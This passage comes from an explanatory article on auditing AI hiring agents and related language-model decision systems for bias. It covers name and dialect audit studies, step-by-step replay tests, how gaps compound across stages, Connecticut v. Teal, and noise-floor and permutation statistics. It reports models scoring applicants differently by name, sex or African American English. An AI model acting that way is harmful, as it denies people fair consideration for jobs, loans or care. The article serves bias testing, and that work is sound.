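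A test for race alone would have missed most of this. On average, Black candidates scored just 0.07 points below White candidates, because the advantage for Black women offset most of the penalty for Black men. The pattern extended beyond GPT-3.5. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' article about the published version of the study, reports that all five models they tested gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

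GPT-3.5 favoured men in one experiment and women in the other. The two teams used different candidates and instructions, and possibly different releases of GPT-3.5. The form of the question could also matter, since one team asked for a yes or no and the other for a score. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a sharper conflict between two earlier studies that tested the same release of ChatGPT 3.5 on résumés. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

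The type of decision also matters. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The male versions received higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, in all ten combinations of model and role. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 more for the male version. In Gao's experiment, the same model had favoured women for phone calls by 1.85 points. An employer who tested only the decision to call applicants could therefore approve an agent that calls women slightly more often but offers them lower salaries.

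The salary gap came partly from differences in wording between the versions. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive", while the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-style wording raised the salary estimate for every model, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

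Like Gao and colleagues, other researchers have found that models favour groups that have historically faced discrimination. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a test of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, using applications for teaching jobs. The models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers changed the instructions, described a mostly White school district or removed the interview transcripts. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps in the same direction, of up to 12 points, after adding realistic context to the prompts.

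Older studies had more mixed results. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) reported racial and gender bias in three models that ranked résumés. Those models measured how closely a résumé matched a job description instead of answering questions about the résumé, and they favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases, according to Keita and colleagues. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method beyond hiring in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write prompts for 70 kinds of decision, then varied the demographic details of the person in each. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2.0 model discriminated against a group in some settings and in favour of one in others. A later version of the study found both patterns across six Claude models.

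*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found no significant average effect of names in four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its main test compared Indian surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with other Indian surnames. Some individual scores still differed widely. For one version of an IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. These examples are weak evidence of caste bias, because the researchers picked them out afterwards from a very large number of scores and also found differences in the opposite direction.

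Recent models seem unlikely to reject many applicants for having a Black or female name when deciding whether to interview them. The evidence for this is weaker for Black men, and the evidence on pay suggests that models disadvantage women. Since the same model can favour different groups in different tests, an employer can't rely on a published result for the model inside its agent. The employer has to test the agent with the instructions it will actually use, and on each kind of decision it makes.

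### When dialect is the signal

Applicants reveal their background in how they write as well as in their names. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models respond to African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, its speakers use "be" for something that happens regularly, as in "they be feelin too real".

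The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning. They also used 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other. They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

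All the models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs than standard English. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models favored conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they favored the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, so these percentages don't predict real verdicts, but they show that the dialect alone could change a decision.

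When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more positive. This contrast was strongest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been through post-training based on human feedback. To see what this training changed, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an older model without such training. They rated the adjectives each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5 when the prompt stated the person's race, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when dialect alone signalled it.

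This comparison gives Gao's conjecture some support because it suggests that post-training can greatly improve a model's response to an explicit mention of race. But the two products may differ in other ways. GPT-3.5's post-training also didn't prevent the preference for White names in Gao's experiment, so human feedback alone can't explain the later reversal.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026 by asking them yes-or-no questions about short texts. One experiment changed the name in a text and another changed the dialect. All 19 models labeled people with Black names hireable slightly more often than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant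 for any single model. All 19 also labeled writers of African American English hireable less often, by an average of 30.5 points, and this difference was significant for 14 of them.

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to test for and left the less visible one mostly untouched. If so, a model could pass a name-based test because its developer expected that test. This explanation is also unproven, but whatever the cause, the same set of models passed one test of racial bias in hiring and failed another by a wide margin.

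The size of the dialect effect is less certain than its direction. The experiment used only 15 pairs of introductions, and Törnberg created the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features wherever they fit. Hofmann and colleagues had found that texts with more of these features produce stronger stereotypes. Few people would use so many in a formal cover letter, so the effect on written applications is probably smaller. It could be more serious for agents that chat with applicants or read interview transcripts.

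Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three newer models to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably. The differences generally grew when a model saw both versions at once, which is worrying for agents that rank applicants against each other.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. They present this as contradicting Hofmann's team, but the two findings are compatible. Hofmann's team asked about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a text as African American English. A model could easily have learned to describe African Americans favourably while still treating their dialect as bad English.

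*Invisible Filters* (2025) found a similar problem in job interviews. GPT-4o scored transcripts of Indian speakers lower than those of UK speakers on all four measures, even though the researchers had removed names and places. Swapping names within the Indian transcripts did not significantly change the scores. But the Indian and UK speakers gave different answers, so part of the gap could reflect what they said rather than how they said it.

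An applicant's name has no bearing on how well they would do a job, but an employer might argue that their dialect does, for example because a job writing to customers requires standard English. That argument is much weaker for a warehouse job, or when a model rates the writer as less intelligent. A tester should therefore use the employer's actual jobs and check which of them depend on the applicant's writing.

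### What a name signals

Keita and colleagues note that a name can suggest a person's social class, education, income and citizenship. If an agent marks down an applicant named Lakisha, it may be reacting to race, to an assumption that she grew up poor, or to both. She loses the interview either way, so the reason matters less to her than to the person trying to fix the agent.

Names can suggest age too. Törnberg's list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which many readers would associate with an older generation. The White names also mix generations, so the effect on the results is unclear. He selected names using a computed measure of how strongly each was associated with a group, and the resulting list of Arab men's names includes Rajesh, which is usually Indian, and Alain, which is usually French.

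Using many names reduces the influence of any one name's quirks. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each racial or ethnic group and put each name on no more than 12 résumés. This doesn't help if a whole group's names share an association, such as with poverty. A tester can check for that by choosing Black-sounding and White-sounding names from families with similar levels of education.

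Another useful check is to replace one White-sounding name with another. If changing Emily to Kristen flips as many decisions as changing Emily to Lakisha, the agent is sensitive to names in general, and the flip rate is weak evidence of racial discrimination. An average gap that consistently favours one group would still be evidence of discrimination.

The model may also fail to infer the applicant's group. In a check on 504 résumés, Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify it. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. These résumés also listed memberships and languages that hinted at the group, so a name alone is presumably a weaker signal. If a test finds no gap for Native American applicants,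 the agent may not have identified them as Native American.

Adding more signals makes the model more likely to recognize the applicant's group, but it also makes it harder to tell which signal caused a gap. Some signals could also count as qualifications, such as a second language, which is useful in many jobs. If testers change only the name, for example by putting a woman's name on a man's application, any other clues to his sex remain in the text and may weaken the effect. Testers should therefore start with applications from both men and women and swap the names in both directions.

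Tests for age or disability discrimination need signals other than names, such as a graduation date or an award from a disability organisation. Keita and colleagues describe a study in which such awards lowered GPT-4's ranking of an otherwise identical résumé. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write such variants automatically in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They warn that a model adding a signal may also change how qualified the candidate seems, so that the two résumés are no longer equivalent. They have the model write a neutral résumé first and then add one signal at a time, with instructions to leave the qualifications alone. Somebody should still read a sample of the pairs, because models don't always follow instructions.

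The method also includes candidates who don't fit the job, to check whether a signal can wrongly promote someone as well as wrongly demote them. In any paired test with yes-or-no answers, changing the name won't change the result for an outstanding or hopeless applicant, so most of the useful information comes from borderline cases. For the same reason, a flip rate measured on borderline applications will overstate how often names matter among all applicants.

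### What identical applications leave out

Name tests can't detect the effect of anything that both copies share, such as a career break or a postcode. Running the test on real applications shows how much of a gap is due to names. Suppose a tester gives each of the 400 women's applications in the running example a man's name, one at a time, and reruns the screening with the other 999 applications unchanged. If 40 of the women would now get an interview instead of 36, their rate rises from 9% to 10%, so names account for one of the three percentage points that separated women from men.

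The other two points come from something else in the applications, such as a missing licence or the deduction for career breaks, which the tester has to check separately. If the tester finds no name effect and stops there, the employer may conclude that its agent is fair even though the whole gap remains.

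## Testing an agent that decides in several steps

An agent usually makes several smaller decisions about an applicant before it books an interview, and the applicant's name can affect any of them. Most of the name tests described so far gave a model one prompt and recorded one answer, so they can't show at which step a gap in treatment begins or whether a small early gap grows by the end of the run.

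### Where a gap can enter

Suppose the agent in the running example also has a search tool and a memory, meaning a file of notes it keeps from one application to the next. A gap can then arise at five points.

Before scoring an applicant, the agent may look up documents, such as the employer's files on similar past applicants. If the search includes the applicant's name, or if the files are mostly about men, the agent may score two equally qualified people using different documents.

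An agent may ask some applicants for more information. A request for proof of a licence delays the application, and the applicant may miss it, but a good answer may raise the score. The tester therefore has to measure whether extra questions help or harm the applicants who receive them.

The agent may score the same application lower under one name than under another. The tester should record the score even if the employer uses only a pass-or-fail result, because Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements.

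The agent then has to use the scores to decide whom to interview, which can mean breaking ties or comparing people near the cut-off. When Roy's team asked models to choose between two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly changed the choice. An agent that works through applicants alphabetically could therefore favour groups whose surnames tend to come early or late in the alphabet.

Finally, the agent's memory can carry unequal treatment from one applicant to the next. After selecting several men, the agent may have notes that describe a strong candidate in terms that fit those men. A test that gives each application to a fresh copy of the agent cannot detect this effect.

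### Replaying one step

Morla and colleagues define the gap at a single step by replay: the tester keeps everything else in the run constant, changes only the group signal that enters that step, and runs it again. For the running example, this would work as follows:

1. Record everything the agent read and wrote at each step, including documents, questions, replies and notes.
2. Choose one step and restore the agent to its state just before it.
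3. Change the name only in the material that this step reads.
4. Run the step several times with each name, since the answer may vary anyway.
5. Compare the outputs, then let the run continue under the original name to see whether the final decision changes.

The gap at the step is an average over all the cases:

gap at a step = average of *d*(output with one group's signal, output with the reference group's signal)

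For a yes-or-no output, *d* is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is a flip rate. For a score, *d* is the difference in points.

Earlier, giving each of the 400 women a man's name throughout the run raised the number of interviews from 36 to 40. Replay can locate the cause. The figures below are again invented:

| Where the man's name appears | Women interviewed |
|---|---|
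| Nowhere | 36 |
| Document search only | 36 |
| Request for information only | 38 |
| Score only | 39 |
| Booking only | 36 |
| Every step | 40 |

The agent's questions and its scores both disadvantage women. Changing the name only at the question step adds two interviews, and changing it only at the scoring step adds three, but changing it everywhere adds four rather than five. One woman would have got an interview after either change, so the separate results count her twice. Separate tests can also miss an applicant who needs both changes to get an interview. Because the results for the steps can't be reliably added together, a tester has to run the whole agent as well as its steps.

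Replaying a run raises problems that a one-prompt test avoids. If the agent asks John a question that it never asked Mary, the log has no answer to it. The tester can write a fact sheet for each applicant in advance and answer every question from that. Changing the name halfway through a run also creates a contradiction, such as a letter addressed to Mary and a score for John, and the agent may react to that contradiction. The tester can avoid this by using an applicant number at every step except the one where the name is changed. If the agent has memory, the tester has to restore the same notes before each replay. The tester can then change the notes deliberately, for example to compare a history of ten successful men with one of five men and five women.

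The agent's own writing can also carry a group signal from one step to the next. Suppose the agent summarises each application and then scores the summary. If it calls Mary "supportive" and John "decisive", hiding the name at the scoring step will not remove the difference. This is a realistic concern because Keita and colleagues found that male-style wording alone raised models' salary estimates. A tester can check for it by giving the scoring step both summaries without names and comparing the scores.

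### Small gaps that multiply

When applicants must pass several stages, the impact ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each stage. In this version of the running example, the agent first checks minimum requirements, then shortlists, then books interviews:

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements | 360 of 600 (60%) | 216 of 400 (54%) | 0.90 |
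| Shortlist | 180 of 360 (50%) | 97 of 216 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Interview | 72 of 180 (40%) | 35 of 97 (36%) | 0.90 |
| Whole process | 72 of 600 (12%) | 35 of 400 (8.75%) | 0.73 |

If an agent decides in three stages, each with a selection-rate ratio of 0.90, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it because 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 is about 0.73. Three equal stages would each need a ratio of about 0.93 to keep the overall ratio at 0.80. With five stages, even 0.95 at each would be too low.

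The later stages are also harder to test, because fewer people reach them. None of the gaps in the table is statistically significant. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the gap for the whole process would be about five standard errors, but the gap at the interview stage would be only about two.

The impact ratio at a later stage can also mislead when an earlier stage has filtered one group more strictly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group is well qualified. The first stage passes all the men but only the 50 well-qualified women. The second stage passes 80% of the well-qualified men and 20% of the other men, so 50 of the 100 men succeed. If it passes only 60% of the well-qualified women, 30 of the 50 remaining women succeed. The second stage's impact ratio is then 1.2 in favour of women, even though it passes well-qualified women less often than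 equally qualified men. Replaying that stage with the names changed would reveal the unequal treatment if the agent is reacting to names.

### A fair total does not excuse an unfair step

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the opposite pattern, in which a later stage makes up for an earlier one, in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three colleagues, all Black, had worked as provisional supervisors in a Connecticut state agency for almost two years. To keep the posts permanently, they first had to pass a written exam, and they failed. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 White candidates (80%), a ratio of 0.68.

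About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the White ones, or 22.9% and 13.5% of those who had taken the exam. The ratio for the whole process was therefore 1.70 in favour of Black candidates. Among those who had passed the exam, the state promoted 42% of the Black candidates and 17% of the White ones, a ratio of 2.49. Multiplying this by the exam's ratio of 0.68 again gives about 1.70.

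The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence, but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities, and the majority reasoned that promoting other Black candidates did nothing for the four who had failed. The state could still defend the exam as job-related. The majority also accepted that a balanced total can be relevant to whether an employer intended to discriminate.

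A disparate impact claim depends on group figures, so Justice Powell argued in dissent that people who used such figures to attack the exam could not object when the employer defended itself with group figures for the whole process. The majority answered that group figures are a way to find an unnecessary barrier, and that the right to compete without that barrier belongs to each person.

Regulators have usually been more lenient than this. Under the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, agencies normally take no enforcement action over one component if the whole process shows no adverse impact. The Court treated this as a policy about which cases agencies bring, so individuals could still sue. The White House is reviewing the EEOC's plan to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing them would end this policy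 too.

An employer therefore can't defend a minimum-requirements check that screens out too many women by saying that the agent later favours the women who remain. *Teal* applies less clearly to steps that exclude nobody by themselves, such as a request for information or a two-point deduction, because the exam in that case was a pass-or-fail barrier. But Title VII also covers classifications that would "tend to deprive" someone of an opportunity, so an applicant could argue that a lower score is enough.

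The table with three ratios of 0.90 raises a different legal problem, because each stage is above 0.80 but the overall ratio is 0.73. The result depends on the exception Congress made in 1991 for a process whose elements "are not capable of separation for analysis" (EEOC, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*). If the stages can't be separated, the applicant can rely on the overall ratio. If they can, she needs other evidence, such as a statistically significant gap in a larger sample.

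Logs that let a tester measure each step therefore weaken the applicant's claim that nobody can separate the steps. She might still argue that recording the steps separately doesn't show that they have separate effects. In the replay example, the steps gave five extra interviews when tested one at a time but four when tested together, so a court could reasonably doubt that each step has its own effect. That argument seems stronger for an agent that rereads its own notes at every step than for one that applies three fixed filters in turn.

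### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues designed AgentFairBench to test whether gaps grow as a model gets more freedom to act. They expected the gaps to grow. Each fictional case came in the six copies described earlier, which differ only in the race and sex suggested by the name. The model scored job candidates. It also decided whether to approve loans, choosing one of five interest-rate tiers, and whether to escalate medical cases, rating their urgency from 1 to 5.

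The researchers then compared five sets of instructions. In the first and simplest, the model decided directly. In the second, it reasoned step by step first. In the third, it played both an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, who had to agree. In the fourth, it could request one more piece of information. The fifth was as long as the step-by-step version but didn't ask for reasoning, to check whether extra text alone changed the results.

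Each of these conditions was still a single call to a model. The model had no tools and received no replies to its requests, and the advocate and the reviewer were roles within one answer. The researchers also left out a planned condition with retrieved documents. AgentFairBench therefore measures how a model responds to instructions that imitate an agent's work, and could not have detected a gap that enters through a search result, an applicant's reply or a memory file.

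The tests covered four models, three from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, with 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. These gave 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions. After a correction for the number of tests, four combinations showed a consistent ordering of the groups. All four were among the 14 in hiring:

| Model | Instructions | Lowest impact ratio | Highest flip rate against the White man's copy |
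|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Decide directly | 0.77 | 17% |
| Sonnet | Advocate and reviewer | 0.88 | 4% |
| Fable | Advocate and reviewer | 0.94 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decide directly | 0.97 | 4% |

In each of the four, White men's names scored lowest on average, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. This fits the recent name tests in which models slightly favoured groups that employers have historically turned away. The differences are small compared with the models' variation from run to run, but they could still matter at a cut-off. For example, when Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50% of the White men's copies and 64.6% of the Black women's. That was the only one of the 34 combinations to fall below the four-fifths line, and it is based on 24 fictional candidates.

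The direction of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table. When Haiku reasoned step by step, it gave Black men the lowest scores. Its gap of 4.54 points between the highest and lowest groups was the largest in the study but narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also used only five names per group, so the effect of a few unusual names could be mistaken for an effect of race or sex. However, White men's names came last again when the researchers added 12 new candidates.

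Gaps did not generally grow as the instructions gave the model more to do. Two of the four significant results came from direct decisions and two from the advocate-and-reviewer version. The main exception was Llama in lending, where the spread between copies rose sharply once the model could request information, but no group consistently did better or worse. The researchers say their sample was too small to rule out amplification, so the result is weak evidence about prompts and almost no evidence about agents that take real steps.

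Requests for more information also showed no reliable gap. In hiring, Haiku requested more information on 16.7% of Black women's copies and 8.3% of White women's, but with 60 decisions per group, chance could easily produce that difference. Llama requested it on 42% to 50% of its hiring calls, which suggests that changing the model inside an agent could change how many applicants have to answer questions.

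The absence of gaps in lending and triage is limited evidence that the agents treat people equally. Haiku approved 93.8% of the borderline loans and escalated only 18.8% of the borderline patients, so a different name could have changed the decision in only a few cases. Llama's lending decisions were more evenly split between approvals and denials and still showed no consistent gap, which makes a large effect in lending less likely. The clinician who reviewed the triage cases also objected that triage ranks patients by urgency rather than rejecting them, so the yes-or-no question did not match the real task well.

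### When two agents discuss an application

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested a process with real exchanges between agents. They paired each of 200 job advertisements with three constructed résumés, one strong, one borderline and one weak. In the ordinary procedure, one model read both documents and decided in a single call. In the two-agent procedure, one agent saw only the résumé and argued for the candidate, while the other saw only the job advertisement and questioned the first. The exchange continued until fixed rules produced a pass or a rejection, and typically took eight model calls.

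With GPT-5.5, the two-agent procedure passed 236 of the 600 applications, compared with 200 for the single call. It added 42 borderline applications and rejected six strong ones that the single call had passed. With Claude Opus 4.7, the total rose only from 204 to 213, but decisions changed in both directions among both strong and borderline applications.

The researchers then adjusted the pass mark of the single call so that both procedures passed similar numbers of borderline applications. The two procedures still passed different applications. With GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed the single call in all three runs and 36 passed the two-agent procedure in all three, but only 24 were in both groups. No pass mark for the single call could reproduce the two-agent selection.

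Gao and Jiang did not compare demographic groups, and they warn that their résumés are unsuitable for claims about fairness. But their study shows that the procedure around a model can change which candidates get through, even when the model and the number of passes stay about the same. A name test that finds no discrimination in the single call would therefore be poor evidence about the two-agent version.

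The design also adds steps that can be tested. The agent that argues for the candidate could make a weaker case under some names. The other agent never sees the résumé, so a tester could take arguments written under different names, remove the names, and compare the decisions that agent makes from them.

Before any exchange began, a simple rule rejected applications whose skills list contained fewer than 10% of the required skills. It rejected 203 of the 600 applications, including nine borderline ones. Changing an applicant's name could never affect the result, because the rule only matches skills. But if one group more often described its skills in sentences instead of a list, the rule could reject more of that group. Testers would find this problem only by comparing pass rates at that stage. Because the rule is a pass-or-fail barrier like the exam in *Teal*, a good final result would not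 excuse the problem.

### When a group of models is more biased than its members

Some systems give the same case to several models and have them discuss it until they agree. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested groups of three different models on two standard datasets. The models predicted which customers of a German bank were a high credit risk in one, and which Americans earned more than $50,000 a year in the other. The profiles stated each person's sex. The models either commented on each other's answers in rounds or wrote independent drafts and then revised them.

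The researchers measured the difference in accuracy between men and women, among other gaps. These are three of their groups on the income task, with the gap for each model working alone and for the group under both forms of discussion:

| Models | Gap for each model alone | Gap after discussion in rounds | Gap after independent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
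| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. Testing the models separately would not have predicted either result.

Discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly. Compared with a member working alone, the median change was a 3% fall on the income task and an 8% fall on the credit task. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on income and 45% on credit. Gaps in false positive rates sometimes grew far more. These percentages exaggerate the danger when the original gap is tiny, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 is an increase of 200%.

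The example of the first group is also less dramatic than it looks. The income test used 488 people, so a few predictions could explain the difference between 0.115 and 0.133. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the models were less accurate for women or for men.

The changes may come partly from writing out reasons rather than from the discussion itself. In the example prompts that Madigan and colleagues published, a model working alone had to answer without giving reasons, while a model in a discussion had to explain its answer. A lender could separate the two effects by asking each model to explain its answer before it sees the other models' answers.

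## Telling a real gap from noise and from effects of the test itself

Many of the gaps reported so far are only one to three points, and a language model's score for the same application can vary by that much between runs. When Morla and colleagues submitted identical inputs more than once, Anthropic's Haiku model repeated its earlier score only 34.8% of the time. A tester who gets 74 for Emily and 71 for Lakisha can't tell from those two numbers whether the name affected the score.

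### Why the same application gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "72" has a probability of 40% and "75" a probability of 35%, repeated calls will return both scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely fragment. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

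Even at temperature 0, which should make the answers identical, a model often answers the same request differently. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. Companies that host models process many customers' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the hardware adds numbers. When two fragments are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can determine which one the model picks, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. An applicant's score can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Even on a model they ran themselves at temperature 0, Morla and colleagues once sent three identical requests and got two different decisions.

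### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the variation that remains when a tester submits the identical input again. For a yes-or-no decision, the tester runs the same application *R* times, counts the *k* runs that end in an interview, and works out how many pairs of runs disagree:

noise floor = *k*(*R* − *k*) / [*R*(*R* − 1)/2]

If the agent chooses to interview an applicant in 3 of 10 runs of the same application, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 47%. Someone who ran that application once under each of two names would therefore get different decisions nearly half the time, even if the agent ignored names.

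Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted how it ranked. The flip rates in the name test by Gao and colleagues are similar, at 2.3% to 15.2%, so without repeat runs nobody can tell how many of those flips the names caused.

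Subtracting the floor from the flip rate doesn't solve the problem, because a real effect adds very little to the flip rate:

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

In the legal example, the agent interviews the applicant in 30% of runs under her own name and 40% under a man's. The noise floors for the two names are 42% and 48%, which average 45%, and the expected flip rate when the name is swapped is 46%. The ten-point disadvantage therefore raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate no higher than the noise floor is not evidence that the agent is fair.

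The direction of the flips is much more informative. In this example, only the man's version gets an interview in 28% of comparisons, and only the woman's does in 18%. McNemar's test, described earlier, uses this imbalance and needs one run per copy if there are enough applications. To find effects that cancel out across applications, the tester has to run each application several times under each name.

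A noise floor also applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority decision from five runs, their main model's floor fell by 39%. An employer whose agent decides after a single run can't use the lower figure.

### The highest of six scores against the lowest

It is easy to make an error when comparing more than two groups, as Morla and colleagues did in an early draft of their study. They scored six copies of each application and measured the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest. To find out how much of the spread was noise, they compared it with the average difference between two runs of one copy. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as substantial disparity.

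Rolling fair dice illustrates the error. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six differ by 4.1, even though no die is biased. The gap grows because six rolls have more chances than two to produce an extreme value.

The general formula uses *F*(*x*), the probability that a single score is no higher than *x*. For *k* scores from the same distribution,

expected spread = ∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)^*k* − (1 − *F*(*x*))^*k*] d*x*

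The highest of the *k* scores is above *x* unless all of them are at or below *x*, so the probability that it is above *x* is 1 − *F*(*x*)^*k*. The lowest is above *x* only if every score is, which has probability (1 − *F*(*x*))^*k*. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the probability that *x* lies between the lowest and highest scores, and integrating this over all *x* gives the expected distance between them.

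If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected spread is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six. The ratio is 2.25, so almost all of the 2.4 in the draft was an artefact. The factor depends on the number of groups:

| Groups compared | Expected spread, relative to the difference between two runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose an agent says yes to a weak application 10% of the time, whatever the name. Two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six copies get mixed answers 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

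A rough correction is to multiply the two-run difference by the factor in the table. If repeat runs differ by 4 points on average, six copies should spread over about 9 points even without discrimination. Morla and colleagues prefer to build the floor from repeat runs. For each application, they repeatedly draw six values at random from its variation and record the spread. Each application needs its own floor because some are much noisier than others. An earlier version of their calculation pooled the noise from all applications, which made the floor too high and could have hidden a real gap.

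With the faulty comparison, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and instructions appeared to exceed the noise, but only ten did with the corrected one. All ten came from a model that repeats itself so exactly that its noise floor is close to zero, and dividing by a number that small makes even a small spread look large. For such a model, the tester needs a test that doesn't use the noise floor.

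### Shuffling the labels

If names make no difference, the six scores in a matched set could have gone to the six names in any order. The shuffling test, which statisticians call a permutation or randomisation test, compares the real results with what other orders would have produced:

1. Average the scores for each group over all the applications, and record the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
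2. Within each matched set, reassign the six labels at random and leave the scores alone.
3. Recalculate the group averages and the gap between them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The p-value is then

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The labels have to be shuffled only within their matched set because some applications are much stronger than others. Shuffling across sets would confuse differences between applicants with differences between names.

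The test has to use group averages because shuffling the labels changes them but leaves the spread within each set the same. If six copies of an application score 70, 72, 73, 75, 76 and 80, the spread is ten points whichever name goes with which score. A test based on spread would therefore always give a p-value of 1, even for an agent that puts Black women last every time.

The spread and the shuffling test can also disagree without either being wrong. A wide spread is noise if a different group comes last each time. A two-point gap that recurs across most applications may not noticeably widen the spread, but the shuffling test can still detect it, as it did for the four small hiring gaps in AgentFairBench. The test shows that the labels matter, but not which group is treated worse. A tester who picks out the lowest of six groups afterwards needs fresh data to confirm the choice.

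### How small a gap the test could have found

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size. Morla and colleagues estimated it by simulating their own procedure. With 24 applications and two runs of each copy, the shuffling test would detect a gap of 0.8 times the standard deviation of run-to-run noise 98% of the time, but a gap of 0.5 times only 66% of the time. With 36 applications and three runs, it would detect the smaller gap 97% of the time. If an agent's scores for one application typically vary by 4 points, the smaller gap is 2 points, which could easily make an applicant near the cut-off miss an interview.

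A shorter calculation is enough for many tests. The smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% level is about 2.8 times the gap's standard error. In the running example, the standard error was 2.0 percentage points, so the comparison of 600 men with 400 women could reliably detect only gaps of 5.6 points or more, and the actual gap was 3 points.

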